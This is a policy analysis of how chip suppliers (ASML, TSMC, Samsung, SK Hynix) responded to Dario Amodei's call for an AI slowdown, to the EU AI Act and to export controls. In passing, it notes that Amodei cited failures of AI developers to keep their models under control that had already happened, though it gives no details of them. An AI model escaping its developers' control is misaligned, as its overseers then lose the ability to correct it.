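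A slowdown of this kind also might not reduce chip sales much. Developers use chips both to train new models and to run existing ones, which the industry calls inference. If the number of users keeps growing, inference will need more chips even if new models arrive less often. 박 makes this point and quotes Bank of America, which dismissed the dispute as "noise" compared with the long-term trend in AI investment.

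Anonymous sources in the chip industry told reporters much the same. One at a memory company told 박 that customers kept asking for more and that there was no sign of smaller orders. Liu (2026), in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand*, found the same expectation among industry sources in Taiwan. Some of these people may work for TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix, but their remarks about orders don't address whether Amodei was right about the danger.

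### Huang and Tan answered the safety argument

A reply to Amodei could address whether AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down, whether slowing down would hurt chip sales, or both. A company can discuss sales at length without addressing the danger. At least two chip executives outside the four companies did address the danger.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected Amodei's call. At a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, he said that forecasts of AI leading to human extinction had no basis in science. Donald Trump phoned during the interview and called such forecasts a scam, and Huang replied that the president understood the complexity of the issue well. 민 attributes Huang's position to Nvidia's interest in selling more computing power, which may be right but doesn't show that Huang is wrong. A better objection is that Amodei cited failures of control that had already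 happened as well as forecasts, and the reported remarks don't address those failures.

박 (2026), in *AI 속도조절론 반박한 브로드컴 CEO "칩 수요 안 꺾여*, reports that Hock Tan, chief executive of the American chip designer Broadcom, told the broadcaster CNBC that the company's sales forecasts hadn't changed, because demand for inference would grow along with demand for training. Broadcom expects to sell $115 billion of AI chips in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion the year after. Tan agreed that the use of AI needs proper governance and safeguards, but said that AI is a tool for people and not something beyond control.

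Tan's answer is the more useful of the two because he takes a position on the disputed question of whether developers can keep their models under control. He wants governance of how people use AI, so Broadcom gives up little by agreeing to it. Microsoft, which buys many accelerators, went further the same week by publishing principles under which it could give up some of a model's autonomy or performance to keep people from losing control of it.

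Nvidia and Broadcom are both customers of TSMC. On 24 July, Nvidia's Huang and Broadcom's Tan posed for a photograph at an AI summit in San Francisco with Altman, South Korea's president and the two most important Korean chip leaders, Chey and Samsung's Lee Jae-yong. Lee and Chey therefore had direct contact with people on both sides of the argument before it became public.

### What the four companies said from September to November

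SK Hynix had the first occasion to respond to Amodei's essay. On 18 September, six days after it appeared, chief executive Kwak Noh-jung spoke in California at the company's annual forum for chip engineers and researchers. He said that the AI industry couldn't exist without memory, that demand would stay high as AI kept growing, and that SK Hynix would protect its "overwhelming" market position. A report on the speech, *곽노정 SK하이닉스 "HBM 이어 차세대 메모리…AI 시장 지배력 지킬 것* (권, 2026), contains nothing about safety or the call for a slowdown. It draws on SK Hynix's newsroom, so it reflects what the company wanted people to read. The forum exists partly to attract talent, and Kwak had no particular need to raise an awkward subject there. But he assumed in his forecast that AI would keep growing, although the heads of the leading developers had called for a slowdown less than a week earlier.

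Asked on its 28 October results call whether AI demand would last, SK Hynix said there was much discussion of adjusting the pace of AI investment. It saw this as customers checking more closely whether individual projects were workable and profitable, then deciding when and how fast to spend. 이 (2026), reporting for the news agency Newspim, presents the answer as a response to recent market worries about investment.

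SK Hynix's answer is easy to misread because it used the same expression that Korean newspapers had used for Amodei's proposal, 속도조절 ("adjusting the pace"), with the word "investment" in front of it. Amodei wanted developers to slow down so that they could make their models safe, while SK Hynix was describing customers who are proceeding more carefully so that they can make money. By late October, investors were worrying about interest rates and returns, and SK Hynix probably took the question to be about those concerns. Its reply doesn't show whether the company agrees with the safety argument.

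SK Hynix supported its confidence with figures from its customers, the largest data-centre companies, which had reported cloud revenue 30% to 80% higher than a year earlier and order backlogs two to five times as large. It added that a few technology companies no longer determine demand, because ordinary businesses and governments that don't want to depend on foreign AI are also building their own systems (governments' efforts are called "sovereign AI"). If interest rates slowed some projects, the company said, these buyers could make up for the lost demand.

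Reporting on TSMC's 15 October results call for Reuters, Lee and Blanchard wrote that the company saw no sign of a slowdown in what it calls the AI megatrend. Wei said TSMC was planning prudently for 2027, citing rising component prices and the economy, which he said were hurting sales of consumer goods. This was probably not a reference to the September debate, since he had given nearly the same warning in July, before Amodei's essay appeared.

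Wei said recent developments in AI were very positive for chip demand, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片需求強勁 魏哲家：上修今年全年營收增幅至44%* (2026). He welcomed the spread of open-source models, which make AI cheaper to adopt and so increase the need for advanced chips. Open models also make a slowdown harder to enforce, since a developer can't recall a model that others have already downloaded. Wei added that every technical approach to AI would need the most advanced chips.

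聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) reports that TSMC sent teams to the US to look at data centres under construction and check their power supply. TSMC wanted to confirm that customers could use the chips they had ordered, so that it wouldn't build factories for demand that never arrived. The teams were satisfied that the cloud companies, which are TSMC's customers' customers, were ready. TSMC could also have asked these companies how they test their AI models, but nothing in Wei's reported remarks suggests that it did.

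An outside analyst connected AI's dangers to TSMC's sales. Before the company reported its results, the analyst, from the trading platform eToro, told AFP that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers paced their spending because of either financing costs or a slowdown by AI labs. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) includes his comment alongside TSMC's own statement, in which the company mentions only strong demand.

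On 23 November, TSMC issued a written statement in response to what Taiwanese media called "noise" about the AI market. NOWnews' *AI市場雜音不斷！台積電信心喊話：先進製程需求依舊強勁* (2026) printed it in full. TSMC said that demand for AI was growing by the day, that AI agents were increasing it further, and that advanced chip capacity remained short. Much of the statement repeats Wei's October remarks, and it does not mention safety or the call for a slowdown.

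ASML reported its results on 14 October. Fouquet said that customers had raised their forecasts because of the "size and duration of AI-related investments", as Jacob reported, and were asking for more machines every day. In April he had promised shareholders to do everything possible to keep ASML from becoming the industry's bottleneck, but he now said the company would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. A news search found no ASML response to Amodei's essay, though Fouquet may have responded in Dutch, at a private event or in an interview that the search missed.

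Samsung signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but neither of two accounts of its 29 October results call includes a remark about safety. Responding to fears that the chip boom had peaked, executives said that AI investment would reach a record in 2027 and that memory would remain scarce through 2028, according to 이 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung's record $80.4B Q3 profit fails to impress investors* covers this part of the call under the heading of "overspending concerns".

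Samsung's memory business predicted that "industry-wide competition for AI leadership" would keep driving investment in AI infrastructure, according to finanzen.at's *Samsung Q3 Operating Income Surges* (2026). Competition among developers also makes a slowdown difficult, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Samsung didn't say that it wants the race to continue, but its forecast depends on it. It published that forecast less than seven weeks after several of the leading AI developers had said they would prefer to go more slowly.

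The next day, the heads of Samsung's two divisions sent messages to staff for the company's 57th anniversary (황, 2026, *삼성전자 57주년⋯DS '호황 경계'·DX 'AI 혁신' 강조*). Jun Young-hyun, who runs the chip division, warned employees that the current boom doesn't guarantee future competitiveness and told them to be humble and treat customers fairly. Roh Tae-moon, who runs phones and appliances, called the changes AI is bringing an opportunity for growth and wants to redesign eight areas of work around AI. Neither message, as reported, mentions the dangers of AI. Jun's caution is about Samsung's technology, which he thinks has not fully recovered, even though his division earned 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter.

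### Why they may have kept to demand

The leaders have probably talked mainly about business because nobody asked them about anything else. Financial analysts ask the questions on results calls, and they want to know about orders and margins.

The companies also have customers on both sides of the debate over AI risk. Huang, whose company buys from TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, thinks the talk of catastrophe is unscientific. Altman and Amodei, whose companies use the finished accelerators, want to slow down. Any supplier that took a side would annoy somebody it depends on, and saying that demand is strong avoids this. The suppliers' leaders may also think the safety of AI models is a matter for the people who build them. Their public statements fit all of these explanations equally well, so we can't tell from them whether Wei, Fouquet or Lee privately shares Amodei's worry.

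SK Hynix expects governments and ordinary businesses to make up for projects that large customers delay, and TSMC's C.C. Wei expects open models to create new users for advanced chips. If they are right and a few American developers train new models more slowly, the chipmakers will sell the same accelerators to someone else. A voluntary slowdown would then do little to limit the world's supply of AI computing power, and governments that wanted to limit it would have to restrict chip production directly.

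## What do the companies want from laws that govern AI?

ASML has campaigned since 2025 for the European Union to delay and simplify its AI Act. The Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on AI developers and users according to how much risk an AI system poses to society. It does not limit chip production, but ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, calls it an obstacle to his business.

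### ASML's campaign on the AI Act

ASML signed the July 2025 industry letter asking for a delay to the EU's AI Act. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that executives of more than 40 European companies sent the letter to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published the full text, which lists Fouquet among the signatories.

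They wanted a two-year "clock-stop" on two sets of duties under the Act. The first, for developers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, was due to take effect in August 2025. The second, for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used where a mistake could seriously harm people, was due to follow in August 2026.

The signatories' best argument was that, a month before the duties on model developers were due to begin, the Commission had still not published the code of practice that would show developers how to comply. They did not ask the EU to repeal the Act, and they accepted that AI "must, of course, be subject to simplified and practical regulation". The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that officials were discussing only the date for applying the code. The duties began on schedule.

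Fouquet was blunter a few months later, soon after ASML invested in Mistral. "Redo regulation, undo regulation, stop red-taping every single thing," he said, according to AnySilicon, a chip industry website. He was talking about European business rules in general and wanted major deregulation instead of small simplifications.

On 5 May 2026, Fouquet and the heads of Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published an opinion piece in newspapers in eight countries. ASML (2026) posted the text on its website. The piece is much vaguer than the 2025 letter. The executives don't name the AI Act or propose an amendment. They want Europe's digital rules to work as "agile guardrails" instead of rigid, detailed requirements. They say companies need the contractual freedom to pool industrial data, protect their intellectual property and use AI in industry "without overlapping constraints".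 The last phrase probably refers to machines that fall under both the AI Act and older product safety laws.

Much of the piece is about matters other than AI law, such as easier mergers, more private investment and a regular forum for executives and politicians. *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (Sterling, 2026) presented it as an appeal about AI law, which is fair because it appeared two days before EU negotiators provisionally agreed on the first amendments to the Act. The amendments postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months and let companies with up to 750 employees follow a simpler procedure, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*.

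The companies got two-thirds of the delay they had requested for high-risk systems. It is unclear how much of that delay they caused. The seven had met von der Leyen in late April, and they now have a standing group, the European Tech Creators, with regular access to her. But The Next Web points out that Germany had been pushing for lighter rules on its own. The simpler procedure does not help ASML, because the company has more than 44,000 employees.

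Fouquet wanted more than a delay. He thought the Commission should draft rules together with the companies that have to follow them, according to tportal's *Šef najvrjednije europske IT kompanije oštro*, which would give companies a say in what the law requires. He also found it odd to write something very complicated and then expect a good result from simplifying it. In an interview with Politico on 21 May, he said Brussels had put up obstacles before European companies could walk, let alone run, according to Delo's *Direktor ASML*. He warned that companies unable to develop AI in Europe would do it elsewhere. HuffPost's *Christophe Fouquet, CEO de ASML, la mayor tecnológica de Europa* reports that he welcomed the softer treatment of industrial AI.

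At a summit in Paris in December, Fouquet and seven other chief executives signed a declaration with leaders including the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, as CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* reports. The governments promised a regulatory framework in which companies can test, certify and scale up European technology, and promised to help AI models advance, according to ABC Color's *Europa se fija 5 proyectos de acelerón tecnológico* (2026). The companies asked for lighter regulation, not subsidies, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Macron told the summit that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate, less than three months after Dario Amodei called for AI developers to slow down.

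It is hard to tell how much this campaign matters to ASML. In its lobbying report, ASML (2026) says it spent €1.77 million on trade associations and similar bodies in 2025, up from €1.2 million in 2024. Its three objectives for 2025 were staying ahead in technology, improving access to world markets, and "corporate alignment". These could cover almost anything, but none mentions AI law by name, even though Fouquet signed the clock-stop letter that year. Signing letters and giving interviews also takes a company little effort or money, so doing so is weak evidence that the campaign is a priority.

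### ASML's stake in Mistral

ASML has a financial interest in how the EU treats model developers. In September 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and received shares and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, took the seat, which ASML (2025) describes as an advisory role. IO+ reports that ASML invested another €400 million a year later to keep its share at around 11%. The two companies also plan to develop computing capacity in Europe for training AI models, so ASML is also becoming a partner in the work that the Act regulates.

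Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the 2025 letter and the 2026 opinion piece alongside Fouquet. A two-year pause on the model duties would have helped Mistral directly but done little for ASML. But Fouquet signed the letter two months before ASML announced its investment in Mistral, so the stake can't fully explain his position, although the companies may already have been negotiating by then.

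ASML's stake in Mistral is also small by ASML's standards. Samsung led Mistral's latest funding round, which valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). At that price, ASML's stake is worth about €2.3 billion, less than half a percent of ASML's market value of about €515 billion in May. ASML has more to gain if Mistral and similar companies buy a great many chips.

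The funding round gave Samsung an interest in the AI Act too. Samsung already sells phones with AI features in Europe, and it now owns part of Mistral, which has to comply with the Act's duties for AI models. An EU investment fund co-led the round, so the return on European public money also depends on Mistral's success.

### Which duties fall on an equipment maker

The Act assigns duties by role, and one company can have several roles. A company can also have duties without developing any AI. In 2025, the Commission consulted on the obligations of providers, deployers, importers and distributors of high-risk systems, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025).

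| Role under the Act | Main duties | ASML | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data; for the most powerful models, also assess severe risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft | Not for Mistral's models, which are Mistral's responsibility | Yes, this is its main business |
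| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, keep records, design for human oversight, show that the system complies before sale | Possibly, if AI performs a safety function in a machine it sells in the EU | If it sells a finished system for a high-risk use |
| User of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, inform affected workers | If it uses AI to screen applicants or assess staff | The same |

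The Act affects ASML most clearly as an employer. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* lists human resources among the ASML functions that use AI, and the Act treats software that ranks job applicants or evaluates employees as high-risk. The duties that apply to such software shouldn't be hard for ASML to accept, because the principles in its *Responsible AI* already include human oversight of every AI system, protection of privacy, fairness and transparency. ASML agrees with much of the Act's purpose but objects to its details and timetable.

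The Act could also apply to AI inside ASML's machines, but only in the few that companies sell or use in the EU. Fouquet told Politico that 99% of ASML's machines go elsewhere. DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* reported that, at one point in 2026, the company had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe so far that year.

None of these duties limits chip production. The Act comes closest to regulating hardware in its test for the most powerful models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the developer must then do more safety work. The Act doesn't limit how many accelerators that developer can buy, and it places no extra duties on the companies that make them.

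The rules that slow ASML's production govern land and buildings. In the Financial Times' *ASML chief warns EU against directing chip supplies*, Fouquet says a factory in Europe takes about four years because of planning constraints and long permit procedures. In the same interview, he mentions AI regulation as another obstacle. Faster permits would let ASML build more machines, but a weaker AI Act would at most affect how many chips European companies want to buy.

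### Do the reasons hold up?

**Cost.** The letter and the opinion piece criticize complex and overlapping rules but don't estimate what compliance costs. The opinion piece does give the signatory companies' combined revenue (€417 billion), yearly research spending (over €40 billion) and patents (213,000). Compliance is unlikely to be a serious burden for ASML, but it could be for a small company, which has fewer lawyers to share the work.

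The argument for delay was sound in July 2025, when companies faced legal duties without the promised guidance. It justified waiting until the guidance was ready, but not, by itself, a two-year delay. By May 2026 the EU had agreed to postpone the high-risk duties anyway.

More broadly, Fouquet claims that Europe never got an AI industry because it regulated AI first. Lack of money is a rival explanation. The Centre for European Reform (2026), a think tank, points out that Europe has no deep pool of private finance for technology companies. It also lists companies that succeeded in Europe regardless, including ASML, SAP, Nokia and Ericsson, four of the seven behind the opinion piece. All four were established long before the AI Act, so their success shows that Europe can produce technology companies but not that the Act is harmless. The signatories also ask for more private capital and a less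 fragmented market.

Fouquet also gave Politico another explanation, that hardly anyone in Europe uses the most advanced technology. He opposes building data centres and chip factories before there is demand for them. If the problem is a shortage of customers, simpler rules would help only to the extent that the current rules deter them.

**Companies leaving Europe.** Fouquet has made this threat before, for different reasons. *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that in March 2025 he warned that Europe's leading companies might leave if they didn't get enough support. That appeal was mostly about Europe standing up to foreign pressure. ASML itself is expanding near its headquarters in Veldhoven, the Financial Times reports, and is exploring a chip design centre with Airbus, BMW and Siemens that may also go there.

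Mistral is a better test, because the Act's duties for models apply to it directly. In the year after those duties began, its valuation nearly doubled and it committed €1.2 billion to data centres in Sweden, on top of a project near Paris. It also plans to expand in the US and Asia, though that is different from leaving. Its growth suggests that a developer can grow quickly under the Act. One company's success can't show that the Act deterred nobody, since we would never hear of founders who avoided it by starting in California.

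The Act's defenders say it helps business. Responding to Fouquet's interview, Regnier said the law supports innovation by building trust, which leads to wider use and more investment. Magnus Brunner, a European commissioner who works on AI, argued in April that EU rules don't stifle innovation. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) describes the selling point as a regulatory environment that may be stricter but is stable and the same in every member state. Uniform rules are a reasonable answer to executives who complain about fragmented markets, because without a common law each country could write its own. Stability is a weaker argument now that the EU has moved the deadlines. Regnier's claim about trust is plausible, but like the companies, he gave no figures.

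Other defenders of the law care more about what the public would lose. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that the EU's turn to deregulation could give up democratic safeguards without fixing the deeper obstacles to European AI. Digital rights groups including La Quadrature du Net and Panoptykon signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which called for the law to be protected. Centre-left members of the European Parliament and watchdog groups also objected when von der Leyen appointed the chairman of Siemens as her envoy for industrial AI, because Siemens belongs to the group lobbying her. Fouquet defended the appointment as industry coming to help.

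ASML's complaint about how the EU introduced the Act is fair, but its complaint about what the Act does to ASML is weak. Fouquet's strongest interest is probably commercial, since more AI in Europe would mean more demand for chips and eventually for the machines ASML makes to print them.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are interacting with generative AI and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, have additional safety duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for Samsung. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

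The Korean law affects Samsung because it sells phones with AI features, whose output must be labelled. Samsung's on-device models are almost certainly far below the threshold for the additional safety duties. SK Hynix sells memory and has little to comply with, but its sister company SK Telecom develops language models, so SK Group has more at stake. Like the EU's law, the Korean law would not require either company to make fewer chips.

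Chey Tae-won, who chairs both SK Group and the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, has given mixed hints about what he wants from AI law. His advice to build quickly sounds like an argument for light rules, but a credible safety law would help with his plan to sell Korean AI abroad on trust. Neither the advice nor the plan is a request to change the Act. Fouquet's campaign doesn't show what Samsung, SK or the chamber want. Any submissions they made on the bill and its enforcement decree would be much better evidence than Chey's hints.

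Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025. The law mostly sets out principles for government and leaves ministries to write detailed rules, so it gives a foundry little to oppose. TSMC's warning to investors about regulatory penalties doesn't show whether it supports or opposes the law, because a company can worry about breaking a rule without objecting to it.

### Would opponents of the AI Act also oppose a cap?

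ASML has backed a public campaign against a law that costs it little. It would probably fight much harder against an output cap, which could reduce orders from the customers outside Europe who buy nearly all its machines. This prediction is based on ASML's sales and would be the same if Fouquet had praised the AI Act. Samsung signed voluntary commitments on AI models in 2024, but it would also have reason to oppose a cap, which would threaten the growth of its chip business.

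Some of Fouquet's arguments against the Act also apply to a cap more strongly than others. He objects to complicated rules, and a production quota is simpler than the Act, though it may not be once inspectors have to verify it. He fears that Europe will fall behind the US and China, but an international cap would also bind American and Chinese companies if their governments joined, which would weaken his most frequent complaint considerably. His belief that officials should leave industrial decisions to industry applies fully. He has already used it against EU plans to direct chip supplies in a shortage, and a cap would be a far larger intervention of the same kind.

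The campaign shows more about how ASML would oppose a cap than about whether it would. If it did, its executives would probably endorse the aim, join other companies in calling the details unworkable, and ask for more time. Delaying the AI Act means that the same duties begin later, but delaying a cap would let factories keep producing accelerators at full speed, and those accelerators would still be running when the cap took effect. A two-year delay would therefore undo much of what the governments had agreed.

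## How have the companies responded to export controls?

Export controls are the closest precedent for an output cap. Since 2019, controls aimed at China have forced ASML, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC to change what they sell or build. ASML has often objected publicly. The two Korean companies have left most of the arguing to their government, and TSMC has said very little. None of the four is known to have deliberately broken a rule.

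### ASML's machines

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). No government has allowed an EUV machine to go to China since.

Chinese chipmakers bought deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead, which use light of a longer wavelength than EUV and print coarser patterns. The best of them, immersion machines, sharpen the image with a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Factories can make fairly advanced chips with these machines by exposing each wafer several times, which is how China's SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei. The method is slow and wasteful. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts the share of usable chips at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%.

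American officials therefore wanted controls on DUV machines too. Fortune (2023) reported that the US struck a deal in January 2023 with the Netherlands and Japan, where Nikon also makes them. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned that China would learn to build whatever it couldn't buy. From 1 September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion models. The Dutch government let it ship some of them to China until the end of that year, but withdrew part of the permission shortly before the deadline. In 2024 the Dutch extended their licensing to two older immersion models, which the US had already restricted for certain Chinese factories. ASML said it expected the change to have no effect on its financial outlook.

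In April 2024 the US was also urging the Dutch government to order companies, including ASML, to stop servicing sensitive equipment they had already sold in China, Fortune (2024) reported. Such an order would matter because a lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers throughout its life.

ASML appears to have complied with each rule as it came. When the US restricted what American citizens and residents could do for advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. ASML says in its annual report that the measures have limited what it can supply, and that it doesn't control the licensing process or approval criteria. The one serious public allegation against it came in June 2026, when *La guerre des semi-conducteurs passe par ASML* (24matins, 2026) reported that American officials suspected a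 key ASML machine had ended up in China. ASML denied it. These statements don't establish whether a machine reached China, and if one did, a customer or middleman could have sent it without ASML's knowledge.

Christophe Fouquet succeeded Wennink in April 2024. At an investor conference in New York that September, he said the American campaign for export controls had become more "economically motivated", Sterling (2024) reported in *ASML CEO*. He said the national security case was getting "harder and harder" to make, and hoped that resistance from American allies would lead to an "equilibrium" and some stability for the industry, according to van Gerven (2024) in *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”*.

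But he also said at the same conference that existing restrictions were slowing China's progress in chipmaking. That summer he had estimated that China was about a decade behind the US, according to Fortune (2024). If the controls work, they serve some security purpose, whatever other aims governments have for them.

Bits&amp;Chips' *ASML CEO sets heart on more assertive EU* reports that Fouquet wanted the Dutch government and the EU to push back against the US. He said geopolitics gave ASML "even more reason to stay in the Netherlands", close to the policymakers who could protect it.

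### How much ASML sells to China

China's share of ASML's sales rose steeply after 2022 and has since fallen by almost half. Reported shares differ because some cover only new machines, while others include servicing and upgrades. The 33% that news reports often give for 2025, for example, seems to be the share of machine sales.

| Period | China's share of machine sales | China's share of all sales |
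|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | |
| 2024 | about 40% | 36.1% |
| 2025 | about 33% | 29.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% | |
| All of 2026 (forecast) | | about 20% |

The annual shares of all sales for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML, and the shares of machine sales for 2022 and 2024 come from Hindustan Times. The quarterly figures come from The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* and The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. A single quarter can be misleading, as China's share jumped from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third (Taipei Times, 2025), while ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, was telling investors to expect "more reasonable business" the next year.

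Sales to China boomed as the controls tightened. According to heise's *Lithography systems*, ASML attributes this to working through old orders from Chinese customers it had "underserved" before 2022. Chinese companies also had reason to buy early, since they could expect more controls to follow. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Both explanations are probably true. Governments planning an output cap can expect the same rush if they announce it long before it takes effect.

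China's share of ASML's sales has fallen largely because ASML's other customers are buying so much more. Multiplying China's share by ASML's total sales gives about €10.2 billion from China in 2024, €9.5 billion in 2025 and just under €9 billion in 2026, a fall of about an eighth in two years. Over the same period, ASML's sales to everyone else roughly doubled, mainly because of AI.

### The MATCH Act

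On 2 April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the US Congress. The House version originally covered every immersion DUV machine, however old or slow. Under the Senate version, the US would first try to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to adopt comparable controls. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) gives the deadline as 150 days after the bill becomes law, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the US Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself. It could claim that power because the machines contain American technology.

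The Senate version also covers machines already in China. ASML would need a licence to repair or update those in designated factories, and the department's policy would be to refuse.

ASML's main objection is that the bill would push China to build its own machines. In May, Fouquet asked a Reuters reporter how long it would take him to plant a garden if someone left him in a desert and cut off his food. "It's a matter of survival," Fouquet said. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in publicizing the argument, quoted the passage. On 14 October, when ASML announced its results, Dassen told reporters that limiting immersion machines might slow China but was "not going to stop" it. He also said he was optimistic that common sense would prevail.

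Fouquet was much calmer on that day's call with investors. He agreed that losing access to ASML's tools would give Chinese companies more motivation, but said they still had "a very, very long way to go", as Asianet Newsable reported. The two executives don't strictly contradict each other, but supporters of the bill could quote Fouquet in its favour, since delaying China by many years is roughly what they want.

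In November, at a forum also attended by Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, Fouquet argued against a ban on servicing. According to 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), he said Chinese factories would keep running if ASML's engineers left, because other technicians would soon take over. The article is a weak source, a Chinese technology site's post on a platform for user uploads. It adds that ASML would lose steady income and information about how customers' machines are running. A pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times goes further and expects a Chinese company to hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

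Other forecasts suggest that a servicing ban would do real damage. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would start producing fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. Both forecasts could be right, since a machine can keep running while its performance gets worse. Nobody has tested either on this scale, and ASML has a financial interest in the more reassuring one.

Dassen estimated that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%. The lost revenue would be more than €6 billion, based on this year's expected sales. According to IO+, the figure usually cited for ASML's service revenue in China is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen was presumably also counting new machines that customers wouldn't buy without support.

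The companies won some changes. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 36 to 8 for a bill that lawmakers had narrowed in response to industry objections. It would have US agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment and press allies to control it. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the leaders had softened the servicing provision, so that toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned from doing so.

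The value of this concession depends on how often officials approve licences. The Senate version already let companies apply for them but directed officials to refuse. If that instruction has been removed, ASML could keep much of its service business; otherwise, the change is mostly in the wording. As of early December, Congress had not passed the bill.

### Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China

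The controls affect Samsung and SK Hynix mainly as buyers of equipment. Samsung makes flash memory, the kind that stores data in phones and laptops, at a large plant in Xi'an, China. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. All three plants need a steady supply of tools and parts, many of them American.

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send American chipmaking equipment to advanced factories in China. Within days it exempted Samsung and SK Hynix for one year. That month, SK Hynix told investors that in an extreme case it might have to sell its Chinese factory or move the equipment to South Korea. It presented this as a contingency plan and never carried it out.

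South Korea's government negotiated for a longer exemption, and in October 2023 the department made it indefinite by naming the companies' Chinese plants "validated end users". This status lets the plants receive listed tools without a separate licence each time. Both companies welcomed the decision, and Samsung credited close coordination between the two governments.

The indefinite exemption lasted about two years. On 29 August 2025, the department announced that it would withdraw it at the end of December. It said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing factories, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. The department called the exemption a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, because US chipmakers had no such privilege. SK Hynix responded that it would stay in close contact with both governments and try to limit the effect on its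 business.

At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that the US had approved annual licences for Samsung and SK Hynix for 2026. Their factories stayed open, but the companies now have to apply every year and can't be sure of approval. TSMC's plant in Nanjing, which makes older types of chip, also lost its exemption and received an annual licence.

Under these terms, the US lets the factories keep producing but won't license equipment to expand them, which is closer to an output cap than anything it has imposed on ASML. Samsung and SK Hynix had already agreed to a similar limit in return for American subsidies. The CHIPS Act of 2022 bars companies that take its money from expanding their advanced capacity in China by more than 5% over ten years. The companies can therefore accept a limit on a factory's growth, at least when they are free to build the next one elsewhere.

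### TSMC and the chips in Huawei's products

Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and probably brought in about a seventh of its revenue in 2019. In May 2020 the US barred foreign chipmakers from using American technology to make Huawei-designed chips without a licence. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last shipments to the company that September. Although TSMC knew those sales were about to end, it raised its 2020 growth forecast in July because other customers wanted the capacity.

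In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and had itself reported the matter to the Commerce Department. The chip seems to have come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip from TSMC. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

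In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used for AI, and TSMC told the affected customers it would suspend their orders from 11 November. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on its trade blacklist. It also issued a rule under which foundries must assume that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless an approved designer or packaging company confirms that it does not.

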